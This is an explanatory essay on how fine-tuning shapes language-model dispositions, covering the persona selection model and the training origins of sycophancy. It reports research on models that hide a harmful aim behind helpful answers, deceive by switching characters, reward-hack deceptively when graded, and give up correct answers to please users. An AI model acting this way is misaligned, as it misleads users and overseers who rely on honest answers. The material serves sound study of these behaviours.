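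A penalty for moving away from the starting model does little harm when that model already does roughly what the developer wants. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model's solutions were already varied, with a diversity score of 0.91. After training with the strongest penalty, the score was 0.93 and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty left the model solving only 20.7%, while a method that rehearsed correct solutions found during training reached 81.6%. The penalty can also be too weak, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a very small penalty weight, β, will push a model towards a handful of valid answers and away from the base model's variety.

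The formula also ties a model to the checkpoint it was trained from, which need not be the base model. DPO has the same ideal solution, for example, but in Olmo 3 its frozen reference copy had already been through SFT. If a developer trains in several rounds and takes a new reference copy after each one, the advantages add up. Three rounds with an advantage of 5β each have the same ideal result as one round with an advantage of 15β, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 77%.

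The formula doesn't apply to SFT. As Korbak and colleagues explain, SFT fits the model to the examples in a dataset, whatever probability the model gave them before. The loss on a reply is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely replies produce larger losses, about 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. A developer can use SFT to insert a behaviour that the base model never shows, then strengthen it with reinforcement learning. The behaviour's low starting probability doesn't prevent this change, though later training might undo it, a tendency some researchers call elasticity.

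A more basic gap is that the formula treats each prompt separately, so it gives no prediction for the millions of prompts users will send that were not in the assistant's training data. A useful account of dispositions has to explain how training on some prompts changes replies to others.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model offers such an explanation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic named it in February 2026 but don't claim the idea is original. Jacob Andreas had argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting a text well involves modelling its writer's beliefs and aims. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described base models as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. In 2025, nostalgebraist, also pseudonymous, argued that developers had defined far too little of the Assistant's character, so models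 had to fill in the rest.

Marks and colleagues claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also claim that fine-tuning then refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits are a key influence on how the finished product behaves.

In Marks and colleagues' more formal statement, the base model has many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and every training example is evidence about which is right. For a character c and training replies y₁ to yₙ to the prompts x₁ to xₙ, this can be written as

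P(c | data) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁|x₁,c) · … · P(yₙ|xₙ,c)

P(c) is the weight pretraining gave the character, and P(y|x,c) is the probability that the character would give reply y to prompt x. This has the same form as the penalized-reward formula, except that training reweights whole characters rather than single replies.

In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A simple case with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there are only three candidates for the Assistant.

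| Character | Weight before training | Chance of using an archaic name | Weight after three archaic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modern writer | 98% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 19th-century writer | 1.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Modern lover of old bird names | 0.5% | 50% | 25% |

After three examples, the model gives almost no probability to the ordinary modern writer. If the 19th-century writer always says there are 38 US states, the model will now give that answer about 75% of the time, although no training example mentioned a state.

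The 19th-century writer was three times as likely as the bird lover before fine-tuning and still is afterwards. A thousand more bird names wouldn't change that ratio, because both characters are equally likely to produce them. An example that one character is more likely to produce, such as a correct answer about the number of states, would change it immediately. In this theory, pretraining determines which character the model favors when the fine-tuning data fits both equally well.

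### What should persist and what should change

If the theory is right, traits from pretraining should persist where the fine-tuning examples don't distinguish between characters. Marks and colleagues give several possible examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Probably no one trained these models to talk as if they had bodies, but most characters in the pretraining data have them. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-finished sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a common goal of fictional AIs.

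Fine-tuning should easily change the traits its examples bear on, along with traits that tend to accompany them in people. Suppose a developer wants the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The Assistant could learn to reply that it can't share them, or to claim falsely that it doesn't know what they are. Both replies protect the instructions, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false one will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. The best-known example of this kind of spread is emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code leads a model to express malicious aims in other contexts.

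The theory allows fine-tuning to teach new abilities. No persona in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so Claude has to learn it in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also leaves the model with a distribution over characters rather than a single one, and the conversation provides further evidence about which character is speaking. Marks and colleagues argue that many-shot jailbreaks work because a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can outweigh what the model learned in training. A character that fine-tuning made improbable may therefore reappear in an unusual enough context.

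### How strong is the evidence?

Researchers already knew much of the evidence for the theory when Marks and colleagues wrote. This is a weakness because the prediction depends on the starting weights P(c), which nobody can measure. If the 19th-century writer and the bird lover swapped weights in the example, the model would answer "38 states" only 25% of the time, and a supporter of the theory could explain that result just as easily.

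Testing a new prediction is more informative. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) predicts that if the Assistant's possible characters come from pretraining, the base model should recognize their writing. Amram gave Olmo 3 Instruct a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram filtered out answers that looked harmful or unusual.

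The base model scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. The difference between the two log-probabilities measures how strongly the answer favours the harmful character over the neutral one, which is the evidence term in the Bayesian formula. Summed over 30 answers, this difference separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a random batch from the harmful model would score higher than a random batch from the ordinary one 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When Amram asked models directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and Olmo 3 Instruct scored 0.36. A base model from the Qwen family did nearly as well as Olmo's own base model, so the signal isn't specific to Olmo.

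This is good evidence that base and fine-tuned models share a detailed picture of how such a character writes. However, the hidden wish came from a prompt rather than training, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning works by selecting characters. The method also couldn't distinguish a secretly harmful model from a secretly friendly one when they wrote only number sequences.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that the effects of personas on a model's answers generally keep their direction across training stages, while their strength changes unevenly. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, detect emotion as accurately in base models as in fine-tuned ones, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. However, the result doesn't distinguish that theory from a rival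 one in which fine-tuning assembles a new character out of old concepts, because both need such representations to exist before fine-tuning.

Marks and colleagues warn that interpretability research may suffer from a streetlight effect, in which researchers find mainly what is easiest to see. Representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that fine-tuning creates. Researchers would then find mostly inherited representations even if new ones strongly influenced the model's behaviour. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of the features it examined were new. Such features often relate to refusal, false information or the markers of the chat format, and a feature that governs refusal can greatly affect behaviour even if few features are new.

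Some behaviour seems to conflict with the theory because no human character would act that way. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered no and then corrected itself. Near-gibberish strings can get a model to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model is simulating the Assistant badly, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C would pass that error on to a scientist character. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any strange behaviour can count as a bad simulation. It needs an independent test of whether the model is simulating a character.

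### Is there any agency outside the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything an AI system does. They are particularly concerned with agency, roughly meaning having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. In the "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, the underlying network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, which is why the view is named after a fictional monster. In the "operating system" view, at the other extreme, the network only runs the simulation and all the agency belongs to the characters.

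An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trained the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to write as Bob whenever the Olympics came up and as Alice most of the rest of the time. The system would be deceptive even though neither character lied, and someone who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

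One experiment shows that fine-tuning affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message proposing a coin flip, with a task the model liked for heads and a harmful one for tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" an 88% probability and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each about 50%. This rules out the idea that a fine-tuned model is purely a neutral predictor of text. It doesn't settle whether the preference exists outside the Assistant character, since the Assistant's traits may also affect how the model writes other characters.

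Marks and colleagues expect most agency to come from personas because a pretrained model can already simulate people with goals, and adapting that ability is easier than building something new. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without pretraining, as it did in programs that learned Go from scratch. The more fine-tuning a language model gets, the more opportunity there is for this to happen. They didn't notice their theory about personas becoming less useful during 2025, when fine-tuning expanded substantially, but they say they are less confident that it will hold for future systems.

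### Objections from heavier reinforcement learning

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. The pretraining data contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so a model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate from human-like characters. Because training on programming and mathematics problems is very different from how people develop their values, that extrapolation could lead to values that no thoughtful person would endorse.

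One reply to the essay is that the model would never have to invent a new character, because motivations that earlier training had strengthened would mostly carry through as its abilities grew. Another is that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent role models either. Neither the essay nor these replies settle whether the model's values would survive the process. The essay's conclusion depends on how values generalize under far more training than anyone has studied.

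The LessWrong post *rl creates split personas* raises an objection about present systems, though it offers no new experiments. It argues that when a coding task gives full marks for cheating, training on it teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable *in tasks like this one*. Other training counteracts the general lesson, but part of the narrow one survives. The model ends up with a well-behaved character in conversation and a different one in hard coding tasks. If so, alignment training may never produce a reliably aligned model as long as other tasks reward misconduct.

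The post also describes how reinforcement learning could produce behaviour that started at zero probability. Rewarding a slightly bad action makes somewhat worse actions more likely in similar situations, and training can then reward those too. The penalized-reward formula doesn't capture this process because it treats each reply as independent, whereas a real network generalizes from one reply to similar ones.

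An Anthropic experiment quoted in a comment on the post is consistent with this view. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real cases of cheating. When the model could tell it was being graded, it pursued high scores, even by harmful or deceptive means. When there was no obvious grader, it appeared aligned and showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment. A simple version of the persona selection model would have predicted a character that behaved badly more generally.

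The result is compatible with Marks and colleagues' account, since they never claimed that the Assistant's character is consistent across contexts. But the more its character depends on context, the less a developer can predict from ordinary conversations how it will behave when a task rewards cheating.

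## Is sycophancy learned in pretraining or in fine-tuning?

Researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy almost since they began measuring it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace the dispute to 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters were sycophantic, and that instruction tuning made them more so. The same year, nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

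Sharma and colleagues, also in 2023, attributed sycophancy to human preferences. They analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for RLHF and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People and reward models sometimes rated a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correct one. If raters reward agreement, RLHF should train models to agree, and this became the usual explanation for sycophancy.

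Newer studies of public checkpoints suggest that the two sides were largely measuring different behaviours. Base models already follow claims in their input. Abandoning an answer just because a user objects seems to come mostly from fine-tuning, although the evidence for this is weaker because base models are hard to test in conversation.

### Influence and firmness

Most studies of sycophancy report how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this rate mixes how far a claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They separate the two with multiple-choice questions, where they can read the model's probability for each letter directly. Each question appears once on its own and once after a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They then compute

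gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The gap between the model's top answer and the suggested option, measured without the suggestion, shows how firmly the model holds its answer. The push measures how much the suggestion narrows that gap. The model flips to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

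A model can seem independent of a user's opinion when it is only firm in its answers. In a hypothetical example, two models know the right answer and a user suggests a wrong one.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, no suggestion | 60% | 98% |
| Probability of the wrong answer, no suggestion | 20% | 0.5% |
| Gap without the suggestion | 1.1 | 5.3 |
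| Push | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gap with the suggestion | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion shifted the fine-tuned model twice as much as the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so the study covered four base models. Fine-tuning increased the typical lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20, but raised accuracy on MMLU by at most three percentage points. The finished models typically gave their top answer a probability of 0.89 or more, although they answered only 57% to 71% of the MMLU questions correctly.

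The push from "I think the answer is X" varied much less. Within a single model, the gap was several times larger for firmly held answers than for loosely held ones, while the push differed by at most a factor of two or three. How often a model flips therefore depends mostly on the size of its gaps. To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model answered correctly into five groups by gap, then compared models on questions with similar gaps.

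Fine-tuning does much more than size to make a model hold firmly to its answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model held its answers less firmly than the 8-billion-parameter assistant. Firmness isn't always an advantage, because a model that holds firmly to a wrong answer will also resist correction from a user who is right.

### Base models already defer to a stated answer

Yao and colleagues wrote 40 kinds of sentence that name an answer, varying who makes the claim, how reliable that person is and how strongly they put it. For example, a professor says the answer is B, a stranger insists on it, or the user offers it as a guess. Ranking the sentences by how much they move a model toward the named answer shows which sources influence that model most and least.

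Yao and colleagues then took ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor moves the model more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". For each lineage and each of four datasets, they checked whether the base model and the finished assistant agreed on which sentence had more influence. The two models agreed in 196 of 200 cases. This is good evidence that the broad order comes from pretraining, but the count overstates how closely the models match, because Yao and colleagues chose the ten comparisons, the Llama 3.1 base model counts towards two lineages, and fine-tuning did rearrange the middle of the order.

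The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model favored the user's claim over the professor's by 0.75, measured on the same logarithmic scale as the push, while the 70-billion-parameter one favored it by 0.13. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, preference shifted from the user's claim to the professor's as size increased. The assistants showed the same shift towards the professor, so it too probably arises in pretraining.

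Much of the push toward a named answer doesn't require deference. Mentioning an option without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced between half and all of the push that a professor's claim did. In base models, a claim from the professor or the user raised the log-odds of the named answer by only about one unit more than a bare mention did. That difference still multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

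It is debatable whether a base model is being sycophantic when it agrees with an answer or opinion stated in its prompt. Answers stated in text are often correct, and a model that predicts text well should take that into account. The opinion tests by Perez and colleagues raise a similar problem. In one item, a man named Mark says he works on language technology and describes his views on interpreting models. The item ends with a question about whether the reader agrees with a claim about that field, followed by "Answer:". A base model that sides with Mark may simply be predicting what Mark would answer. The tendency becomes sycophancy once fine-tuning has turned the model into an assistant that Mark consults for its own view.

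### Giving way to an objection

In the conversational test, the model answered a question and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving an argument or an alternative answer. The results exclude the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter. The other three base models gave up a correct answer at most 20% of the time in every firmness group, except in Qwen2.5's two least firm groups and on one dataset whose questions have only two options. They almost never gave up a correct answer in the firmest group.

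Every fine-tuned checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly the answers were held. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the loosely held answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. They abandoned between 6% and 52% of the most firmly held answers. The behaviour was already present after SFT, before any preference optimization. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest after SFT and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at each stage.

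Naming an alternative answer had a much greater effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the fine-tuned models adopted the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they adopted it on 61% to 100%. Every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base model gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than an update on evidence, because a model weighing evidence would need more of it to abandon a firm belief than a weak one.

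The base models varied more when the user named an answer. The Mistral base model switched to the user's answer less often as its own answers became firmer, and almost never in the firmest group. The Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time, however firm its own answer had been. Base models therefore keep their answers when the user objects without naming another answer, but not always when the user names one.

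The chat format used in all these conversations weakens even that narrower claim, because base models have not learned to treat it as an exchange between two people. A base model may keep its answer because it repeats the letter it has just written, without treating the user's message as an objection. Yao and colleagues checked that the format made little difference on single questions, but that result may not extend to a second message. They also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The rate clearly rose after fine-tuning in the models Yao and colleagues tested, but it is uncertain how low the rate is in other base models.

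Evidence from model internals supports treating a model's response to a bare objection, such as "Are you sure?", as a separate behaviour from its response to a user who names a wrong answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares which attention heads matter in Llama 3.1 Instruct when users influence it in different ways. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same whether the user stated a wrong answer with the question or proposed it after the model had replied. Only four of the ten were the same when the user made a bare objection. Some of the heads specific to bare objections carried the model's original answer and appeared to suppress it. In this model, at least, the mechanism depends more on whether the user names an answer than on when the user speaks.

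### Three tests at every stage

Yang and colleagues measured a wider range of behaviour in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. They used a separate benchmark for each of three kinds of sycophancy.

SycEval gives the model a maths or medical question and then pushes it towards a wrong answer. The score is the share of attempts in which the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. The opinion test uses items by Perez and colleagues, in which the user describes their views and asks what the model thinks. A score of 50% would mean the model agrees and disagrees equally often. ELEPHANT tests social sycophancy with requests for personal advice and posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model judges whether each reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's account without question.

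| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
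| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

On questions of opinion, all three base models side with the user about 72% of the time, which matches the findings of Perez and colleagues rather than nostalgebraist's. One possible reason is that recent base models were trained on far more text by and about chatbots than OpenAI's older ones. The finished models side with the user 92% to 94% of the time, but the increases came at different stages of training. SmolLM3 had already reached 96% after a midtraining stage on reasoning data. Tülu 3 rose by 12.7 points during SFT and 7.2 during DPO. Olmo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning. A language model grades many of the replies in that stage, so the grader's preferences could have caused the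 increase, though no one has tested this.

Social sycophancy rises mostly during SFT. The largest increases over the base models are in how often a model comforts the user and avoids direct guidance. In its coherent replies to requests for advice, Olmo 3's base model comforted the user 47% of the time and avoided direct guidance 59% of the time. After SFT, these rates rose to 84% and 89%. Human-written replies scored 19% on both measures. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies to the various prompts were coherent enough to score. Even so, the Assistant clearly learns a comforting manner from SFT in all three model families.

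Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is not the main cause of sycophancy, and note that the SFT checkpoints already score at least 92% as high as the models do after preference optimization. On the opinion test, this percentage overstates how much of the sycophancy was present before preference optimization, because the neutral score is 50% rather than zero. If only agreement above 50% is counted, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint has 83% of the amount the model has after DPO, and Olmo 3's has only 68% of the amount that model has at the end of training. Their main conclusion still holds for these three recipes, since preference optimization did not produce most of the behaviour in any row.

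They also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using an internal direction extracted from each finished model. SFT and preference examples activated this direction to a similar degree on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The direction seems to respond to things other than sycophancy, so these results may not show where the models learned to flatter. In Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset, a typical example is a word problem about a farmer weighing his cows, followed by an ordinary solution.

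Human preferences could also have influenced SFT indirectly. Older assistants trained with preference optimization wrote much of the SFT data, so a habit that Olmo 3 learns in SFT could have begun with the people who rated those assistants' replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and can't rule it out.

### Why do the base models disagree?

The SycEval results seem to contradict Yao and colleagues. In these tests, base models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than any of the models fine-tuned from them did.

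SycEval's rebuttals explain much of its conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings. Every rebuttal names a wrong answer, which Yao and colleagues found far more likely to make a model switch than a bare objection. Both studies tested the base model Llama 3.1 and got similar results. It switched about half the time when Yao's user named an answer and 59% of the time in SycEval.

Half of the SycEval rebuttals come before the question, as a note that gives the answer, so they aren't objections. They measure deference to a claim in the prompt, which studies consistently find in base models. The rebuttals also come in four strengths. The simplest only names an answer, and the others add a claim to expertise, an argument or an invented journal article. Giving way to a plausible argument is a different mistake from giving way to "Are you sure?". The published rates pool all these versions, so they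 don't show how much the arguments contributed.

The prompt for base models also encourages them to change their answers. After a rebuttal, it ends with "Revised Answer:", which implies a change and is close to an instruction for a system that continues text. The chat models received no such cue.

None of this explains why fine-tuning *lowered* the scores. The separate results for maths and medicine are more helpful here.

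| Share of correct answers given up | Maths, base | Maths, final | Medicine, base | Medicine, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 25.2% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8% | 60.6% | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 61.2% | 71.9% |

The decline in sycophancy comes almost entirely from maths questions. On medical questions, two of the three models became more sycophantic after fine-tuning and the third hardly changed, so the decline was not general.

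A likely reason is that fine-tuned models rework a maths problem and confirm their correct first answer, but have no such check for a medical fact. Base models are also more likely to make a mistake on a second attempt. SycEval counts any wrong second answer as giving way, even if it isn't the answer the user proposed. Yang and colleagues report no comparison in which the user merely asked the model to answer again, so some of the base models' apparent sycophancy in maths may be ordinary error.

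Using free text and a language model as judge is a less convincing explanation. A rambling or off-topic second answer doesn't count as giving way, so the base models' poor writing should have lowered their rates of giving way. Filtering could still have affected which questions were compared, since a model received rebuttals only if its first answer was coherent.

The two studies are compatible on the main point. Base models often adopt an answer that someone else names, but they tend to withstand a rebuttal that doesn't name one. Every rebuttal in SycEval names an answer, so its results can't contradict the second finding.

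### When does a reward for good replies increase sycophancy?

Preference optimization could contribute to sycophancy even if it isn't the first stage to produce it, by amplifying the sycophancy already present after SFT. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when this should happen in the ideal solution to penalized reward training.

When a user holds a false belief, the model's possible replies can be divided into those that agree and those that correct the user. Each reply has a weight of exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training increases agreement if the agreeing replies have a higher average weight than the correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, the group with the higher average reward nearly always has the higher average weight, but when it is weak, a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can decide the result.

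Suppose the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies get 0, but one in ten is so charming that it gets 4. The average reward is 0.4 for agreement and 1 for correction, so the reward appears to favour honesty.

| Penalty strength | Average weight, agreeing | Average weight, correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
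| β = 4 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 19% |
| β = 1 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 37% |

Training slightly reduces agreement with the strong penalty but nearly doubles it with the weak one, because the charming replies then receive most of the weight. A developer could find nothing wrong in the reward model's averages and still end up with a more sycophantic assistant.

A low starting rate limits how much any penalized reward can increase a behavior. If the model agreed with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same reward and the weak penalty would raise this to 0.23%. Even a biased reward may therefore add little if pretraining or SFT has produced a model that rarely agrees with falsehoods.

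Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to comparisons in which a rater chooses between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. A rater might prefer agreement because it feels kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They suggest that the problem should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

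To see how common a biased reward is, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions containing a false suggestion, then scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies received a higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. They also had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The replies used to measure the bias came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

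This helps explain why the table from Yang and colleagues shows both rises and falls in sycophancy after preference optimization. If the reward favours correction on most questions and agreement on a large minority, the overall effect will depend on the mix of prompts, the penalty and how the model behaved before optimization.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found after preference optimization were in Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why Olmo 3's training recipe stands out that doesn't involve raters who like flattery.

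The study tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 of its checkpoints could answer. After the model replied, the user challenged it in one of 17 ways. Eleven of the challenges, such as "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", didn't suggest another answer, and the other six suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Gave way, no answer named | Gave way, wrong answer named |
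|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT, then DPO on Olmo 3's data | 28.6% | 60.8% |

DPO more than doubled how often Olmo 3 gave way when the user challenged it without naming an answer. When the user named one, the model already gave way almost every time after SFT, which left little room for an increase. This probably explains why DPO had little effect on Olmo 3 in SycEval, where every rebuttal names an answer. A researcher who used only one type of challenge could conclude that DPO is the main cause of sycophancy or that it has no effect, depending on which one they used.

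The comparison in the last row changes only the preference data. Tülu 3's own DPO data reduced its sycophancy under challenges that didn't name an answer, while Olmo 3's DPO data raised it from 11.4% to 28.6%. The effect therefore depends on the data rather than on DPO itself.

In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the better reply comes from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was also more sycophantic on challenges without a named answer, giving way to 13.6% of them, compared with 0.6% for the smaller model. DPO rewards whatever makes a reply look more like the preferred model's writing than the rejected model's, apparently including traits that the prompts never test.

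Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of Olmo 3, each with a different pair of models supplying the replies. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Swapping the labels on the original Qwen pair cut the trained model's sycophancy rate to 0.6%, well below the SFT checkpoint's. The swap isn't a practical remedy, because it trained the model to imitate the weaker teacher, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 39%.

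Larger models in these families are usually more sycophantic, so the gap in ability could be the cause. The OLMo 2 pair helps to separate the two explanations because its 7-billion-parameter assistant is *more* sycophantic than its 32-billion-parameter one. Preferring the smaller model's replies raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%. The effect is small, but its direction matches the preferred model's sycophancy rather than its size.

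The preference data does not appear to teach sycophancy. Only 4% of the 260,000 examples are multi-turn conversations, and only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact. In none of those 11 does the model abandon a correct answer. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false belief, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time.

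Shapira and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which the preferences themselves reward agreement. In Olmo 3, the preferences mostly penalize agreement with false beliefs, but sycophancy increases anyway. Both mechanisms could operate at once in a model trained on human ratings.

Sycophancy is also hard to remove by filtering the data. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, using a method that works for some other unwanted behaviours, and the rate hardly changed. Training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to reproduce the full effect. Ordinary SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of the increase, while six other methods that learn from pairs of replies produced at least as much as DPO. The contrast between the teachers, spread thinly across the data, seems to matter more than any set of bad examples.

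### Which parts depend on the recipe?

The tendency to give weight to an answer mentioned in the prompt is the most stable part of sycophancy. It is present in every base model and remains after every fine-tuning recipe tested. The tendency to accept the user's framing is similarly stable. When users asked for advice, the base models accepted the premise of the question in 91% to 94% of their coherent replies, and the finished models did so in 82% to 96%, compared with 63% for people giving advice. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves this tendency largely unchanged, so a developer who wants the Assistant to question premises would have to train it to do so.

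The comforting manner is also stable across the three recipes that Yang and colleagues studied, but less of it comes from pretraining, and it grows sharply during SFT in each recipe. All three trained on replies from other assistants, so the similarity may come from a shared style in that data rather than from pretraining.

How much credit a model gives to a source depends more on the fine-tuning recipe. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral all gave the professor and the user two to four units more credit than a bare mention. The models built on Llama 3.1 stayed close to the base model's value of about one, even though they used two quite different recipes. This suggests that the base model may also affect how much fine-tuning changes the credit given to sources, but with only four base models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

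Models differ most in how often they give way to a bare objection, where the user disagrees but names no alternative answer. In tests by Blank and colleagues, Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up 45% of its correct answers under bare objections, while Tülu 3 gave up only 5%. When the user named a wrong answer, the figures were 75% and 66%. Both models start from the same base model, so the large difference under bare objections must come from fine-tuning.

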